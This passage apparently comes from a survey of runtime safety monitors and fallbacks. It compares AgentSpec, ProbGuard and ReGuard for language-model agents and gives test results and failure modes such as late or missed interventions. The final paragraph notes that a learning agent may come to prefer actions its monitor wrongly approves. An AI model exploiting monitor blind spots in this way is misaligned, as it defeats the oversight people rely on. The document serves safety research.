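All three designs also assume that the answer arrives before the environment changes. A drone flying at 10 m/s travels 20 metres while a person takes two seconds to respond. It could hover while it waits, but then someone has to know that hovering is safe. A learner that asks for help therefore still needs a fallback, but one that only has to work until the mentor responds rather than forever. Rare requests count as a success in the theorems, but a person who is seldom needed may stop paying attention, as Uber's operator in Tempe did.

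### Language-model agents

Programs built on language models now run code, make purchases and control robots, and engineers rarely have a transition model for such open-ended work. Some recent systems still use parts of the monitor-and-fallback architecture. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) enforces rules that people write. *ProbGuard*, formerly Pro2Guard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), predicts violations from recorded runs. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) trains a monitor and a fallback together, under the name ReGuard.

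| System | How it describes the state | How it predicts risk | What it does instead | Missing guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Conditions in hand-written rules | Checks only the present state and next action | Stops, asks the user, runs a preset action or has the model reconsider | The rules cover every hazard |
| ProbGuard | Yes-or-no facts chosen by experts | Estimates how often the agent stays safe from here | Prompts the agent again or halts it | Recovery is still possible when the alarm comes |
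| ReGuard | A language model's encoding of a text description | Estimates the outcome of the best recovery | Runs a learned recovery policy | The estimate and the policy are accurate |

An AgentSpec rule might require the user's confirmation before any bank transfer to someone outside the family. In tests with a household-robot agent, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the tests show that rules can stop hazards that somebody has already identified. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules, they caught about 71 percent of the household hazards and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. The hand-written rules prevented violations in all eight.

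Some dangers build up over many harmless actions. The ProbGuard paper gives the example of a robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination of facts to another, uses the counts to estimate the probability of staying safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In driving tests, it provided up to 15.8 seconds of warning at a threshold that produced no false alarms. For household agents, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and kept 80 percent of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with prompting.

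ProbGuard estimates risk from what the agent usually does, so it doesn't measure what a fallback could still achieve. Suppose the robot is 90 seconds' walk from the stove with two minutes left, and in past runs it nearly always turned back at about this point. The estimated risk is low, so the monitor waits. If the robot is still in the garden 31 seconds later, no intervention can get it back in time. Miller and colleagues found the same flaw in the switching rule that simulates the learner instead of the fallback. The ProbGuard paper analyses how much data is needed for accurate transition estimates, but accurate estimates wouldn't fix this problem. Halting the robot in the garden would also leave the stove on.

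ReGuard comes closest to a full safety filter. It learns the reachability value described earlier, but from text, and overrides an action when the value indicates that the action would make failure unavoidable. In a simulated driving task, its recovery policy, driving by itself, reached the goal safely in 77 percent of runs. A version with direct access to the car's true position did so in 85 percent, and the best of five language models not trained for the task did so in 40 percent. Those five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is little evidence about current ones.

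A further test shows why the monitor and the fallback have to match. Pandya and colleagues took another recovery policy, which succeeded in 82 percent of runs on its own, and paired it with a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. The pair did little better than the unprotected agent, because the monitor activated the recovery policy when it was too late to recover.

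ReGuard's monitor overestimates its fallback. It flagged only 56 percent of the actions after which the fallback failed. In another test, where the override was advice, ReGuard was given the correct manoeuvre and had to persuade a simulated human driver to make it. Failures fell from 55 to 25 percent with an ordinary driver, but only from 68 to 57 percent with one who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. In a shopping test where the agent had to keep a cart within budget, ReGuard succeeded with seven of only eight starting carts, as did the untrained GPT-4o.

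In all these experiments, the protected agents had finished training. ProbGuard's transition counts would go out of date if the agent kept learning. AgentSpec's rules and ReGuard's values don't depend on how a particular agent tends to act, and one copy of ReGuard protected several language models without retraining. ReGuard could in principle supervise a learner too, but it needs a simulator that reports harmful outcomes, and its definition of safety is fixed when it is trained. The monitor's errors would also matter more with a learner, because an agent rewarded for finishing quickly may learn to prefer actions that the monitor wrongly approves, just as a learning driver brakes as late as its monitor allows.
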